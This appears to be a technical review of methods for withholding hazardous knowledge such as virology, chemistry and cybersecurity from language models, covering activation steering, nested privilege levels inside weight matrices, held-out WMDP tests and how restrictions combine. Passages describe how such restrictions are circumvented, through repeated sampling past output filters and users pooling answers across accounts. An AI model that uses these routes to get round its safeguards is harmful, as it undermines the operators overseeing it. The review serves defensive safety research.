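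The main difficulty for a developer who wants to restrict virology is that dangerous and legitimate questions are often related. A steering vector that discourages answers about growing viruses would probably also discourage answers about growing a live vaccine.

### The experiments behind the theorems

Wolf and colleagues tested their predictions on Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from Meta, and ran further tests on Llama 3.1 8B. They steered the version without safety training to refuse harmful instructions and reject racist statements, and steered the safety-trained chat version the opposite way. They derived each steering vector from 128 pairs of texts and measured each behaviour on 100 instructions or statements.

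The behaviour scores followed S-shaped curves, and a steering strength of r = 2.5 was enough to turn every score from negative to positive. With the same vectors applied, the models answered multiple-choice questions on international law, medical genetics and high-school computer science. The probability of the correct answer fell roughly as a parabola as r moved away from 0, then levelled off near 25%. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the chat model also did best near r = 0. Wolf and colleagues judge the loss in performance at r = 2.5 tolerable.

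They estimated the constants in two ways, by fitting the theorems' curves to these results and by measuring the changes inside the model:

| Constant | From fitting the curves | From measuring inside the model |
|---|---|---|
| Δλ (gain in behaviour) | 0.5 to 3 | 0.1 to 0.4 |
| λσβ (loss of helpfulness) | 0.33 to 0.66 | 0.1 to 0.4 |

The two estimates of Δλ differ a great deal. With a measured Δλ of 0.1 and a starting score of −0.5, the theorem guarantees a score of at least −0.29 at r = 2.5, but the actual scores were already positive. Those scores are consistent with the lower bound, but the theory evidently explains the shape of the curve much better than its size.

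The tests of the assumptions are also weaker than the theorems require. The margin Δ is the smallest gap between any aligned and any misaligned answer, but Wolf and colleagues measured the gap between the two groups' averages. They also formed the groups from the 40 most likely tokens with steering and the 40 most likely without it, which built some separation into the test. For the second theorem, they showed that the changes in the top ten tokens' scores roughly follow a bell curve. This is consistent with random noise, but also with noise that has a small systematic drift, which would be enough to make the loss in performance proportional to r.

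### Prompts that move the wrong way

The first theorem applies to each request separately, while the experiments mostly show averages across requests. Wolf and colleagues' test of harmful instructions always used the model's most likely wording, so each answer switched from one behaviour to the other at a particular steering strength. The average curve was smooth because different instructions switched at different strengths.

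*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) tested vectors built from several types of prompt. All of them strengthened the intended behaviour on average, but 29% to 43% of the samples moved in the opposite direction, and around half did for the behaviours that were hardest to steer. The margin was negative for the samples that moved the opposite way, so the first theorem gives no guarantee for them.

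*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) sorted steering failures by their activations. The most common kind, 30% to 90% of failures, occurred on prompts whose activations pointed against the steering vector. The paper interprets this to mean that the model doesn't represent the concept for those prompts.

A developer can detect some of this risk in advance, because a vector tends to work more reliably when the differences between the paired training texts point in similar directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes earlier experiments on two chat models in which the same behaviours tended to be hard to steer in both, which suggests that the behaviour matters more than the model. Vectors also carried over to new instructions best when the model already tended to behave as intended. This is discouraging for safety restrictions,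 which have to work when the model would otherwise misbehave.

### Whether the gain is linear

On average, the benefit of steering follows the predicted curve at moderate strengths. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the probability of the target concept follows a tanh-shaped curve in a simplified model, where each concept is a separate set of words and training is perfect. When they tested eleven real language models with concepts such as joy, evil and medicine, most of the curves were S-shaped, though at some strengths a few models produced strings of punctuation instead of the concept.

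The pattern does not hold at high strengths. Wolf and colleagues' first theorem implies that the logarithm of the ratio of aligned to misaligned answers grows in proportion to r, however large r becomes. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured a similar quantity in two models and found that it grew linearly at first, then levelled off.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues explain that a layer rescales the activations to a standard size before using them. If the added vector is enormous, the rescaled activations consist almost entirely of that vector, and the output no longer depends on the prompt. Both of Wolf and colleagues' theorems assume that the final representation keeps moving by λ for each unit of r, but the rescaling makes this impossible. The model ends up repeating whatever words the vector stands for, which aren't guaranteed to form an aligned answer.

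### Whether the cost is quadratic

Average performance on general text does seem to fall quadratically near r = 0. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the training loss starts out quadratic in the steering strength, without assuming any random noise. A perfectly trained model is at a minimum of the loss, where the slope is zero in every direction, so a small step raises the loss only slightly and a step twice as long raises it four times as much. They measured the loss on a million tokens of web text and found the same U shape in all the models, followed by a plateau at high strengths. Xu and colleagues likewise found that utility stays near its peak in a narrow range around zero, then declines and stabilises. They saw nearly the same curves when they varied the strength of fine-tuned changes to the weights, so the pattern isn't specific to steering.

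An average can hide effects that are not quadratic. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three models towards about 50 behaviours, one at a time, and had another model score the answers on 67 behaviours. Between a third and a half of all pairs of steered and scored behaviours showed a significant side effect, typically 0.20 to 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4. Steering in random directions moved the scores by only about 0.007. Within the range where the text stayed readable, the side effects grew almost linearly with steering strength.

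A single pattern, a shift between elaborate and terse answers, accounted for about 64% of the variation in these side effects. Using only the unsteered model, Ong and colleagues correctly predicted whether a large side effect would strengthen or weaken a behaviour in 68% to 78% of cases. A popular shortcut, checking whether two steering vectors point in similar directions, explained at most 23% of the variation. One reason is that two behaviours can affect each other in opposite ways. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made it admit uncertainty more often, but steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough.

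This is strong evidence against treating side effects as noise, although most of these behaviours are matters of style and the second theorem concerns correct answers. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found something similar for exam questions. Some weak steering vectors raised a small model's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and reversing the vectors removed the gain or turned it into a loss. A purely quadratic effect would be the same in both directions. In *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), steering was meant to make models judge arguments by their form rather than their content. Scores on factual subjects fell sharply, while formal logic often held up better, as one would expect if the damage depends on what the vector means.

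The two sets of results are compatible. Steering can make a model slightly better at some tasks and slightly worse at others, each in proportion to the steering strength, and these changes cancel in an average over all text. That cancellation doesn't help a vaccine researcher if a vector meant to suppress hazardous virology also makes the model worse at answering vaccine questions. Halving the strength would only halve that damage.

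### How much steering a model tolerates

Raj looked for the strongest useful steering that lowered scores by no more than 1, 3 or 5 percentage points on any of three knowledge and reasoning tests. He did this for seven behaviours, each steered in both directions in four models, and then tested the steering on new questions without changing the settings.

| Allowed loss | Settings with any steering at all (of 56) | Settings that still worked and stayed within budget on new questions |
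|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 |

The effect on behaviour carried over almost perfectly to new questions. Failures at the strictest budget, 1 point, usually came from not meeting the limit on losses. But Raj required statistical confidence that the loss was within budget, which is hard to establish for so small a limit with about 1,500 questions.

Performance fell more on tasks outside the three protected tests. With the settings chosen for a 3-point budget, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by about 10 points on average, and perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6%. Only 64 GSM8K questions were used, so the drop was statistically significant in only 14 of the 56 settings. Even so, a developer who tunes a steering vector against a few benchmarks should expect larger losses on other tasks.

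Some methods better preserve a model's abilities. *Angular Steering* (2025) rotates the activations within a plane instead of adding a vector. It largely preserved benchmark accuracy at every angle, and many scores exceeded those of the unsteered model, but a 3-billion-parameter model lost accuracy over about a third of the range of angles. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) found that uniform steering made a 27-billion-parameter model less coherent as the strength rose, while more targeted variants moved the activations in a more controlled way.

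The broadest comparison still favours prompting. Yang and colleagues tested 23 methods on two models, using up to 500 concepts that the models had to work into their answers. They measured eleven kinds of side effect, from poor fluency to social bias, and averaged them. Steering could express the concepts more strongly than a well-written prompt, but every steering method that did so also caused more side effects. This held for over 99% of the random weightings they tried when the eleven measures counted equally or nearly so, and for about 90% when a few measures dominated. Vectors trained for steering generally did better than those computed as simple differences of averages.

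There is less evidence about using steering to withhold knowledge than about using it to add a concept to an answer. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that steering matched or beat prompting for traits such as personality but did much worse on tasks that depend on knowledge, such as imitating public figures. Its coherence score was 49.3, compared with about 88 for prompting. Raj's tests of refusal are closer to what a developer would need. They scored free-form answers from 0 to 4 for how strongly the model refused. Steering against refusal lowered the average from 2.62 to 2.25. Steering towards refusal also lowered it, to 2.51, even though Raj had chosen the settings because they worked on multiple-choice questions.

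## Limiting which computations a model can perform

A steered model still carries out all its usual calculations, with an extra vector added. In January 2026, Rauba and colleagues proposed withholding some of those calculations instead. They took the idea from the principle of least privilege in computer security, which Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Under this principle, every user and program gets only the access needed for the job. For example, an account that only makes backups can't install software.

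An operating system can lock individual files, but a network has no file for virology. Rauba and colleagues therefore define privilege as the internal computation that a request can reach. A monitor gathers information about the request, an allocator turns it into a privilege level g, and an enforcer applies that level inside the network. The allocator has to

minimise the average of g, while keeping utility at or above a chosen target.

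Applying this formula removes whatever the expected workload doesn't need. The formula doesn't include a target capability, so a developer who wants to restrict hazardous virology in particular still has to find a setting that restricts it.

Rauba and colleagues also give a formula for their objection that repeated attempts can get past an output filter. If a model gives a dangerous answer with probability p, the chance of getting at least one in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 0.1%, a thousand attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one dangerous answer. Lowering the privilege level can make p smaller but never zero, because the model's last step gives every possible token some probability at every level. The paper therefore goes too far in arguing that no amount of repetition brings back a capability that the privilege level has made inaccessible. Only experiments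 can show how much a lower level reduces p.

### How the levels nest

The mechanism comes from Rauba and van der Schaar (2025), in *Deep Hierarchical Learning with Nested Subspace Networks for Large Language Models*, who designed it to let one model run on varying amounts of computing power. Let BA be the product of two thinner matrices that replaces a weight matrix W, with aᵢ for row i of A and bᵢ for column i of B. At level g, the matrix becomes

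W(g) = b₁a₁ + b₂a₂ + … + b_g a_g.

Each term, or factor, measures how far the input points along aᵢ and adds that much of bᵢ to the output. Level g uses only the first g factors. For a matrix that turns 2,048 numbers into 8,192, each factor takes about 10,000 multiplications and the full matrix takes about 16.8 million, so levels with fewer than roughly 1,640 factors take less computation than the full matrix.

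For any input, the output at level g is a linear combination of b₁ to b_g. Level g + 1 adds one more vector, so the outputs possible at one level are a subset of those possible at the next, provided that no row of A is a linear combination of the others. If a₂ were equal to −a₁, for example, every output at level 2 would be a multiple of b₁ − b₂, and the model could no longer output b₁, as it could at level 1. Rauba and van der Schaar prove that linearly independent rows guarantee this nesting, and they found almost perfect nesting in a model they had trained.

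### Preparing the model

The singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one factors. Keeping only the g largest gives the closest possible approximation to the original matrix with that many factors. A developer could try using this approximation and skipping the training.

In practice, truncating a trained model this way severely degrades its performance. When Rauba and colleagues tried it on two small language models, perplexity rose sharply well before the models reached the low levels. Training had tuned the weights to work together at full rank, so the later layers hadn't learned to handle the errors that truncation causes in the earlier ones. Rauba and van der Schaar found the same problem in a small image classifier. Trained only at its highest level, it scored 87% there but averaged 48% at lower levels. Training it at two levels at a time raised these scores to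 88% and 79%.

The adaptation therefore runs each batch of text through the model twice, once at the top level and once at a lower level picked at random. It minimises

e^(−s_top) · L_top + s_top + e^(−s_g) · L_g + s_g,

where L is the loss at each level and the s values are learned along with the weights. For a given loss, the best s makes the weight e^(−s) equal to 1/L, so a level with twice the loss counts half as much. Without some such balance, the weakest levels would dominate the training.

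The adaptation also affects what each factor holds. Every level uses the first factor, b₁a₁, but only the highest levels use the last ones, so training should put the most widely useful content first. Rauba and van der Schaar checked this in a language model and found that the factors shrank from first to last with very few exceptions.

### What a lower level does not guarantee

Nesting proves that a lower level shrinks the set of functions a layer can compute. It doesn't prove that the target capability is among the functions lost. Suppose activations have two coordinates, one carrying hazardous virology and the other carrying the rest of biology, and a matrix passes both on unchanged. Let a₁ and b₁ both be (1, 0), and let a₂ and b₂ both be (0, 1). For the input (3, 5), the two levels give

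level 2: (3, 5)

level 1: (3, 0).

Level 1 does restrict the model, because no input can produce a nonzero value in the second coordinate. But it keeps the whole virology signal and removes the rest of biology. Swapping the two factors would reverse this outcome, and the nesting theorem holds for either order.

The order of the factors depends on the adaptation, which uses general text and favours whatever helps to predict it. Hazardous virology is rare in such text, so it might be in the last factors, but a vaccine researcher's specialised knowledge is also rare and might be there too. Much of virology also rests on common biology, which would remain in the early factors.

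Rauba and van der Schaar do prove something about performance, but for a developer with a capability to restrict it points the wrong way. For a single layer, they show that moving from level g to a higher level h changes the expected loss by at most

C · (‖b_{g+1}‖‖a_{g+1}‖ + … + ‖b_h‖‖a_h‖),

where C depends on the inputs and on how sharply the loss responds to the layer's output. This limits how much performance can suffer, which is what someone saving computing power wants to know. The same limit protects performance on virology questions. In one of their experiments, a language model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another lost only 5 points of accuracy when they halved its computation.

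Lowering the rank can even improve performance. In *The Truth is in There*, Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023) cut the rank of a single layer of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model, without further training. Its accuracy on a test of facts rose from 13.3% to 24.1%, while its perplexity on its own training text rose only slightly. The gains came mostly on facts that seldom appeared in that text. Before the cut, the model often answered such questions with a common word like "the". The discarded components seem to have favoured common words or wrong answers of the right kind, which outweighed facts the model had learned weakly. *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (2024) found the same shift from generic words to correct answers.

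Sharma and colleagues searched for the cuts that helped most, so a typical cut doesn't do this. Still, hazardous knowledge is also rare in training text, and lowering the rank could conceivably bring some of it out. Small improvements are common even in a model adapted for nested levels. When Vanagas and colleagues lowered the rank of one matrix at a time and tested the model on several groups of questions, accuracy rose in 383 of 2,016 measurements, by up to 4.3 points.

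### The original experiments

Rauba and colleagues first tested their method on puzzles whose difficulty they could control. The models had to decide whether a string of brackets was balanced, whether one string was longer than another, or whether a string contained a given pattern. These are average accuracies at the highest level and at the lowest, which keeps a sixteenth of the factors:

| Puzzle | Pythia-1B, highest and lowest level | Qwen2.5-0.5B, highest and lowest level |
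|---|---|---|
| Balanced brackets | 99% and 87% | 99% and 92% |
| Comparing lengths | 99% and 96% | 99% and 71% |
| Finding a pattern | 100% and 76% | 100% and 78% |

A third model, Llama-3.2-1B, lost at most about 4 points on any puzzle. Hard puzzles failed before easy ones, which mostly survived, so a single level for the whole network separates questions more by difficulty than by subject.

They used this to build an allocator that starts at the lowest level and moves up whenever the model's confidence in its answer is low. On the bracket puzzles, it got Pythia-1B to 90% accuracy with an average of 240 factors, while a single fixed level needed 469 to reach 91%. This is a sensible way to use fewer factors, but a poor security rule on its own, because a hard question about hazardous virology would also lower the model's confidence and so raise the level. An operator would need to cap the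 level according to who is asking. The framework allows this, although the allocators in these experiments used only the prompt.

To restrict particular subjects, Rauba and colleagues gave individual feed-forward matrices their own levels. These matrices process each token's vector separately, unlike the attention matrices, which carry information between tokens and were not changed. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, lowering a single matrix's level usually had no detectable effect on performance on biology, chemistry, computer science, mathematics or physics questions, but for a few matrices it had a large effect on particular subjects.

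An automatic search then combined them. Starting from the unrestricted model, it tried lowering one matrix at a time, kept the eight best settings, added another matrix to each, and so on for up to nine rounds. The score rewarded lower accuracy on the unwanted subjects and heavily penalised any drop of more than one point elsewhere. The search found settings that lowered accuracy in chemistry, or in chemistry and biology together, and Rauba and colleagues report no degradation in the other subjects.

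The results show that a selective effect is possible, but they probably overstate its size. The search could keep improving its score by pushing accuracy below the level of guessing, and the description of the search doesn't mention checking the winner on a second set of questions. Rauba and colleagues present the results as a demonstration and write that "theoretical guarantees" for when it is possible to suppress some capabilities while maintaining utility "require future research".

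### A test on held-out questions

In September 2026, Vanagas and colleagues, a team that shares one member with the original study, published a stricter test. They adapted Qwen3-1.7B, which has 28 layers with three feed-forward matrices each. Each matrix had a control with ten levels, so the 84 controls had 10⁸⁴ possible settings. They also changed the adaptation, because they were looking for settings that would restrict just a few matrices. In half the steps, they lowered all the controls to the same level, as before. In the other half, they lowered only one to three randomly chosen controls, each to its own level. The procedure took about 45 hours of GPU time, around half of it for the adaptation.

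The target questions came from WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Vanagas and colleagues split every benchmark in two before measuring anything. The search could use only one half, and they read the results on the other half once, at the end. Each entry below is a drop in accuracy in percentage points:

| Target | Drop on the half used for the search | Drop on the held-out half | Largest possible drop on the held-out half before reaching chance |
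|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 7.5 | 3.8 | 40.1 |
| Chemistry | 16.0 | 5.3 | 22.8 |
| Cybersecurity | 3.4 | −1.0 | 16.6 |

The effect halved in biology, fell by two thirds in chemistry and disappeared in cybersecurity, where the restricted model did slightly better than the unrestricted one. Even in the successful settings, the restricted model kept most of its capability. It answered about 61% of the held-out biology questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. In chemistry, 5.3 points is roughly a dozen answers.

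Shrinkage like this is normal when a search picks the best of many candidates. Suppose 200 settings all lower the score by 4 points, and each measurement has an independent random error of about 3 points in either direction. The best-looking setting would appear to lower the score by about 12 points, but on new questions the drop would be about 4. Vanagas and colleagues tried to guard against this by choosing settings that did well under repeated resampling of the questions, instead of the one with the top score. The effect still shrank by half or more. An unchecked search, like the one in the original study, could easily make a restriction look several times stronger than it is.

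The held-out results also show how selective each setting was. The rows below are the three settings, and the columns give the drop on each group of held-out questions, with a minus sign for a gain:

| Setting meant to restrict | Biology | Chemistry | Cybersecurity | Related college subjects | Unrelated subjects | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.2 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 9% |
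| Chemistry | 3.9 | 5.3 | 0.9 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 10% |
| Cybersecurity | 3.8 | 4.9 | −1.0 | 0.6 | −1.9 | 12% |

The biology setting lowered scores in chemistry more than in biology. All three settings, including the one meant for cybersecurity, had about the same effect on the two sciences. The biology setting also lowered scores by 2.9 points in subjects such as philosophy and US history, not much less than in hazardous biology. On this evidence, the search found settings that somewhat harm scientific knowledge in general rather than isolating any one hazardous subject.

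A second model, SmolLM2-1.7B, gave no better results. Only the drop in biology was clearly distinguishable from zero on the held-out half, and the chemistry setting raised chemistry scores by about 4 points. All three settings exceeded the perplexity limit.

### The perplexity limit and cybersecurity

Vanagas and colleagues found no cybersecurity setting for Qwen3-1.7B that kept the rise in perplexity within the 10% limit, so they used the one with the smallest rise, 12%.

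One test checked whether the search had missed a good setting by lowering each of the 84 controls on its own to each of its nine lower levels. Of the 756 trials, 586 stayed within the limit. Among those, the 90th-percentile reduction in the model's preference for the right answer was about 20% in biology, 24% in chemistry and 8% in cybersecurity. Allowing much higher perplexity didn't close the gap between cybersecurity and the other two subjects. Few individual controls had much effect on cybersecurity, so the search had few useful settings to choose from.

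Cybersecurity seemed harder to disrupt partly because the unrestricted model had fewer correct answers to spoil. It answered only 43% of the cybersecurity questions correctly, against 68% in biology and 53% in chemistry. Vanagas and colleagues therefore selected 87 questions from each subject that the unrestricted model had answered correctly, matched for its confidence in the answers. On these questions, they could no longer detect a difference between cybersecurity and biology. Chemistry was still easier to disrupt, and a strong trial spoiled about 10 percentage points more of the answers in chemistry than in cybersecurity.

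Chemistry, rather than cybersecurity, is thus the unusual subject. In another experiment that fits this reading, they ran the chemistry search using only the controls that looked least promising. They expected this search to fail, but it still lowered the chemistry score by 7.4 points on the search half, about half as much as the normal search did. If even badly chosen controls lower chemistry scores, a drop in those scores is weak evidence that a setting acts on the part of the model that stores its chemistry knowledge.

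The matched analysis used the search half and was done after the held-out results, so it can suggest explanations but not confirm them. Cybersecurity knowledge may be spread over many matrices, or the model may compute it in the attention matrices, which had no controls. It may also lie in the early factors, which all levels except the lowest keep. This last possibility would be a case of the two-coordinate example in a real network, and researchers could test for it by removing factors from the beginning or middle of the sequence instead of the end.

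### Removed or only hidden

Vanagas and colleagues tested whether their settings removed knowledge or masked it. They measured the relative masking gap with linear probes on the final layer, using the gap in the model with scrambled answer letters as the reference. On held-out questions, the settings' gaps were 13% of the reference gap in biology, 7% in chemistry and −5% in cybersecurity. They conclude that the settings remove knowledge rather than mask it.

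Comparison with scrambling is too lenient a test for effects this small. Scrambling hides about 40 points of biology knowledge, while the biology setting lowered the score by only 3.8. If the setting had masked all 3.8 points and removed nothing, the gap would still be only about 9% of the gap from scrambling. The measured gap was 13%, so the comparison can't rule out that the whole biology drop was masking. Chemistry is better evidence, since masking its whole drop would have produced a gap of about 23%. But the chemistry probe had low accuracy even on the unrestricted model, so its accuracy could not fall much further. The cybersecurity score did not drop.

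A further test suggests that the knowledge survives. Vanagas and colleagues trained a separate probe at every layer, expecting accuracy to fall at the restricted layers if the settings removed knowledge there. The probes still recovered the answers after every restricted layer, including the last. This is unsurprising, because a layer adds the output of its feed-forward matrices to the incoming vector, so anything already in the vector bypasses the restriction.

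The two findings are consistent. A model that still gets 61% of the biology questions right must carry most of the answers in its final layer, so a probe should be able to recover them there. "More removal than masking" can apply at most to the few percentage points of accuracy the model lost.

Deeper cuts may remove an ability entirely. Rauba and colleagues told a version of Pythia-1B trained on the bracket puzzles to write a poem about the moon instead of answering. At 512 factors or more, a linear probe could still read the right answer from the final layer. At 64 or fewer, the probe's accuracy fell to about chance, which would be hard to explain if the restriction had only blocked the output. However, at that level the model had also largely lost the ability to solve the puzzles when asked normally, and the experiment did not test whether it could still do anything else. Settings that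 keep perplexity on general text within 10% of its original value cut far less deeply.

The adaptation itself may be the weak point, because training on general text does not concentrate hazardous knowledge in the factors that a lower level discards. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method for models made up of many small sub-networks, called experts. The method uses 250 million tokens to shift hazardous knowledge into a few of these experts. Removing those experts lowered WMDP scores by 11.1 to 38.9 points and mildly reduced general ability. Removing other parts of the same size did not have this effect on WMDP scores.

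## Combining several restrictions

Suppose an operator withholds hazardous virology from one user, Ana, and offensive cybersecurity from another, Ben. A third user, Carla, should get neither. The operator has already found and tested a setting for each domain and would like to apply both to Carla without starting again. Ana and Ben can also get around their restrictions if Ben asks the model Ana's virology questions and Ana asks it Ben's hacking questions. Testing each setting separately doesn't show how well the two work together for Carla, or what Ana and Ben can obtain by cooperating.

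### Meets and joins

Vanagas and colleagues analyse these cases for any system of independent controls with ordered levels, such as privilege levels on separate weight matrices. A setting gives every control a level. One setting is below another if none of its levels is higher and at least one is lower. Here is an example with four controls, each with ten levels:

| Setting | Control 1 | Control 2 | Control 3 | Control 4 |
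|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology withheld (Ana) | 4 | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| Cybersecurity withheld (Ben) | 10 | 5 | 6 | 10 |
| Meet | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 |
| Join | 10 | 7 | 10 | 10 |

The meet of Ana's and Ben's settings takes the lower level of each control, so it applies both restrictions at once. Carla would get this setting. The join takes the higher level of each control, and is the lowest setting that allows everything that either setting allows. If two settings lower entirely different controls, their join is the unrestricted model.

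The operator can apply the settings in any order, since the lower of 7 and 5 is 5 either way. Order can matter for changes to the weights. *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (2024) combined knowledge editing, unlearning and compression, and found that the order substantially changed the outcome.

### Adding restrictions for one user

Vanagas and colleagues prove that virology stays suppressed when the operator adds the cybersecurity restriction, if lowering a control never raises accuracy on the target questions. The combined setting, called the meet, is at or below both individual settings, so its accuracy can't exceed that of either. If the virology setting alone keeps accuracy within 5 points of guessing, so does every combination that includes it.

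The assumption is false for individual controls, since lowering one raised accuracy in 383 of the 2,016 measurements. But the proof uses the assumption only to compare a combination with its parts, and small exceptions weaken the guarantee without invalidating it. If a combination suppresses accuracy by at most 2 points less than its parts do, the guarantee weakens from 5 points above guessing to 7.

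Vanagas and colleagues measured how much suppression is lost when settings are combined. They grouped thirteen settings for Qwen3-1.7B into 54 pairs and 24 triples and compared each combination with each of its parts, for a total of 180 comparisons. On the questions used to choose the settings, the combination suppressed its target less than the part alone did in 102 comparisons. On held-out questions, this happened in only 35, and the loss was never more than 2.4 points, which could be due to chance.

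These are the held-out results for combinations of the three main settings, as drops in accuracy in percentage points:

| Restrictions in force | Biology | Chemistry | Cybersecurity | Related college subjects | Unrelated subjects | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | 6.8 | 6.9 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 6.0 | 18% |
| Biology and cybersecurity | 5.0 | 9.4 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 22% |
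| Chemistry and cybersecurity | 3.5 | 6.9 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 27% |
| All three | 6.1 | 9.0 | 0.3 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 37% |

The biology setting alone had lowered the biology score by 3.8 points, and adding the others lowered it further. Under the theorem, a combination preserves a successful restriction, but none of these restrictions was successful in that sense. With all three applied, the model still answered about 59% of the hazardous biology questions correctly.

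### A failed test for masking

Vanagas and colleagues hoped to use combinations of restrictions to tell whether a setting removes knowledge or only masks it. If a setting only masks knowledge, adding another restriction might disrupt the masking and bring back some of the suppressed answers, which should not happen if the knowledge is gone. An auditor could then detect masking with query access alone. Before looking at the held-out questions, they recorded a prediction that settings with larger masking gaps would lose more of their suppression when combined.

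Across the thirteen settings, the correlation on the selection half was 0.88, and random reshuffling would produce one that strong only about once in 10,000 tries. On the held-out half it was −0.39, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few settings.

Luck can produce such a correlation without any masking. Suppose two settings each truly lower accuracy by 4 points, but luck on the search's questions makes the drops look like 12 and 6 points. A probe unaffected by that luck falls by 4 points for both, so the masking gaps look like 8 and 2 points. Nobody selected the combinations, so suppose they show the true drop of 4 points for each setting. When combined, the settings then appear to lose 8 and 2 points of their effect, exactly matching their gaps.

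The reshuffling test didn't catch the mistake, because it only checks whether the two columns of numbers could have matched by accident. Here they matched because the same luck had inflated both. *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009) calls this mistake "double dipping", which means using the same data to select something and then to analyse it. Recording the prediction in advance didn't prevent the mistake either, and only fresh questions exposed it.

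The detector may still work on settings that mask heavily. It had little to detect on held-out questions, because none of the thirteen lost suppression on average. But it would miss the purest kind of masking, because scrambled answer letters stay scrambled whatever other restrictions the operator adds.

### Pooling answers

Vanagas and colleagues prove that a group of users who work together does at least as well in every domain as its best member there, because the others can pass their questions to that member. Ana and Ben can therefore get around both of their restrictions, and no choice of settings would prevent this while each may use what the other may not.

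A domain withheld from both users may not stay withheld when their settings are joined. Suppose one account has the biology setting from the experiments and the other has the chemistry setting. On held-out questions, these settings lowered chemistry scores by 4.5 and 5.3 points, but their join lowered them by only 1.2. Joins that included the cybersecurity setting were identical to the unrestricted model, because the joined settings had no lowered control in common. Vanagas and colleagues therefore require a restriction on a group to hold at the join, which separate tests of the members can't establish.

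This requirement may be stricter than necessary. The join combines both members' computations inside one network, while the members can only exchange finished answers. The proof doesn't show that the members can do everything the join can by exchanging answers.

Agents can complete some forbidden tasks together just by exchanging results. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) represents abilities as rules that may have several prerequisites. If a forbidden goal requires two abilities and two agents have one each, neither can reach the goal alone, but together they can. Spera concedes that the example is deliberately minimal and that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades. Still, joint prerequisites are common in practice. They appeared in 42.6% of the multi-tool tasks in Spera's sample from public benchmarks.

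An operator can reduce the problem by using one standard setting for each domain. If everyone who may not use hazardous chemistry has a setting at or below the same chemistry setting, their join is also at or below it, because the higher of two levels within a limit is also within that limit. The chemistry restriction then holds at the join to the same extent as when the operator adds restrictions for one user. A group could still assemble a dangerous result from steps that are each permitted to at least one member.

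### The precedent in computer security

Computer scientists had already found that a system built from secure parts can be insecure. McCullough (1988), in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties*, studied systems that handle both secret and public messages. McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, explained the central counterexample.

Two machines process secret messages. When someone tells a machine to stop and it has no secret message waiting, it prints "nothing to cancel" half the time. If each machine works fast enough that it never has a message waiting, it prints the notice half the time whatever the secret user does, so a public observer learns nothing about what that user does.

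The two machines can be connected so that each one's secret output becomes the other's input. If the secret user sends nothing, both machines print the notice a quarter of the time. If the secret user sends a constant stream of messages, one machine always has a message to process, so they never both print it. An observer who sees two notices therefore knows that the secret user sent nothing. The pair leaks about a sixth of a bit per symbol, although neither machine leaks anything alone.

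McLean traces the problem to feedback. The security property in this example still holds when one machine only passes messages to the next, but it can fail when messages also come back. A stricter property, separability, holds even with feedback. It requires every permitted public behaviour to be possible alongside every permitted secret one, so it suits only systems in which public events don't affect secret ones.

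Users who paste one account's answers into another account's prompts create a similar loop. McLean's theorems concern what an observer can infer about secret activity, not how well a model answers questions, so they don't apply directly. But they are a reason to test pooled use in which users pass answers back and forth between accounts, as well as the case where they divide up the questions.

### Why the damage is hard to predict

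Vanagas and colleagues prove that no formula can give a useful upper bound on the collateral damage from two restrictions applied together if its only inputs are the accuracy lost under each restriction alone.

The proof uses each answer's margin, which is the model's score for the right option minus its highest score for a wrong one. The model answers correctly as long as the margin is above zero. Suppose every retained question has a margin of 1.0 and each of two restrictions subtracts 0.6. Either restriction alone leaves a margin of 0.4, so the model makes no errors. Together they leave 1.0 − 0.6 − 0.6 = −0.2, so every answer is wrong. A formula for combined damage that covers every case must therefore allow for total loss of utility even when neither restriction causes measured damage alone.

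The two effects simply add up in this model. The result is surprising because accuracy shows only whether a margin is positive, not how much a restriction has reduced it.

Vanagas and colleagues found slight signs of this in Qwen3-1.7B. On held-out questions from related college subjects, margins combined roughly linearly across the biology and chemistry settings, with a slope of 0.66 where exact addition would give 1. Of 92 questions that the model answered correctly under each setting alone, it got three wrong when both were applied together.

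The damage was much larger in SmolLM2-1.7B. No single restriction lowered accuracy on unrelated subjects by more than 1.6 points, so the separate losses add up to at most 4.8 points, but the three together lowered it by 17.1. Unlike most of the suppression results, this loss was almost the same on both halves.

Each restriction alone had already raised SmolLM2's perplexity beyond the 10% limit, so calling them harmless is slightly generous. Perplexity responds to small changes in the model's probabilities, so it can rise while accuracy still looks fine. In Qwen3-1.7B, the combined effect on perplexity was also fairly predictable. The three settings separately multiplied perplexity by 1.09, 1.10 and 1.12, which makes 1.34 if the effects are independent, and the measured figure was 1.37. Since each setting alone raised perplexity by at least 9%, combining them was bound to exceed the 10% limit.

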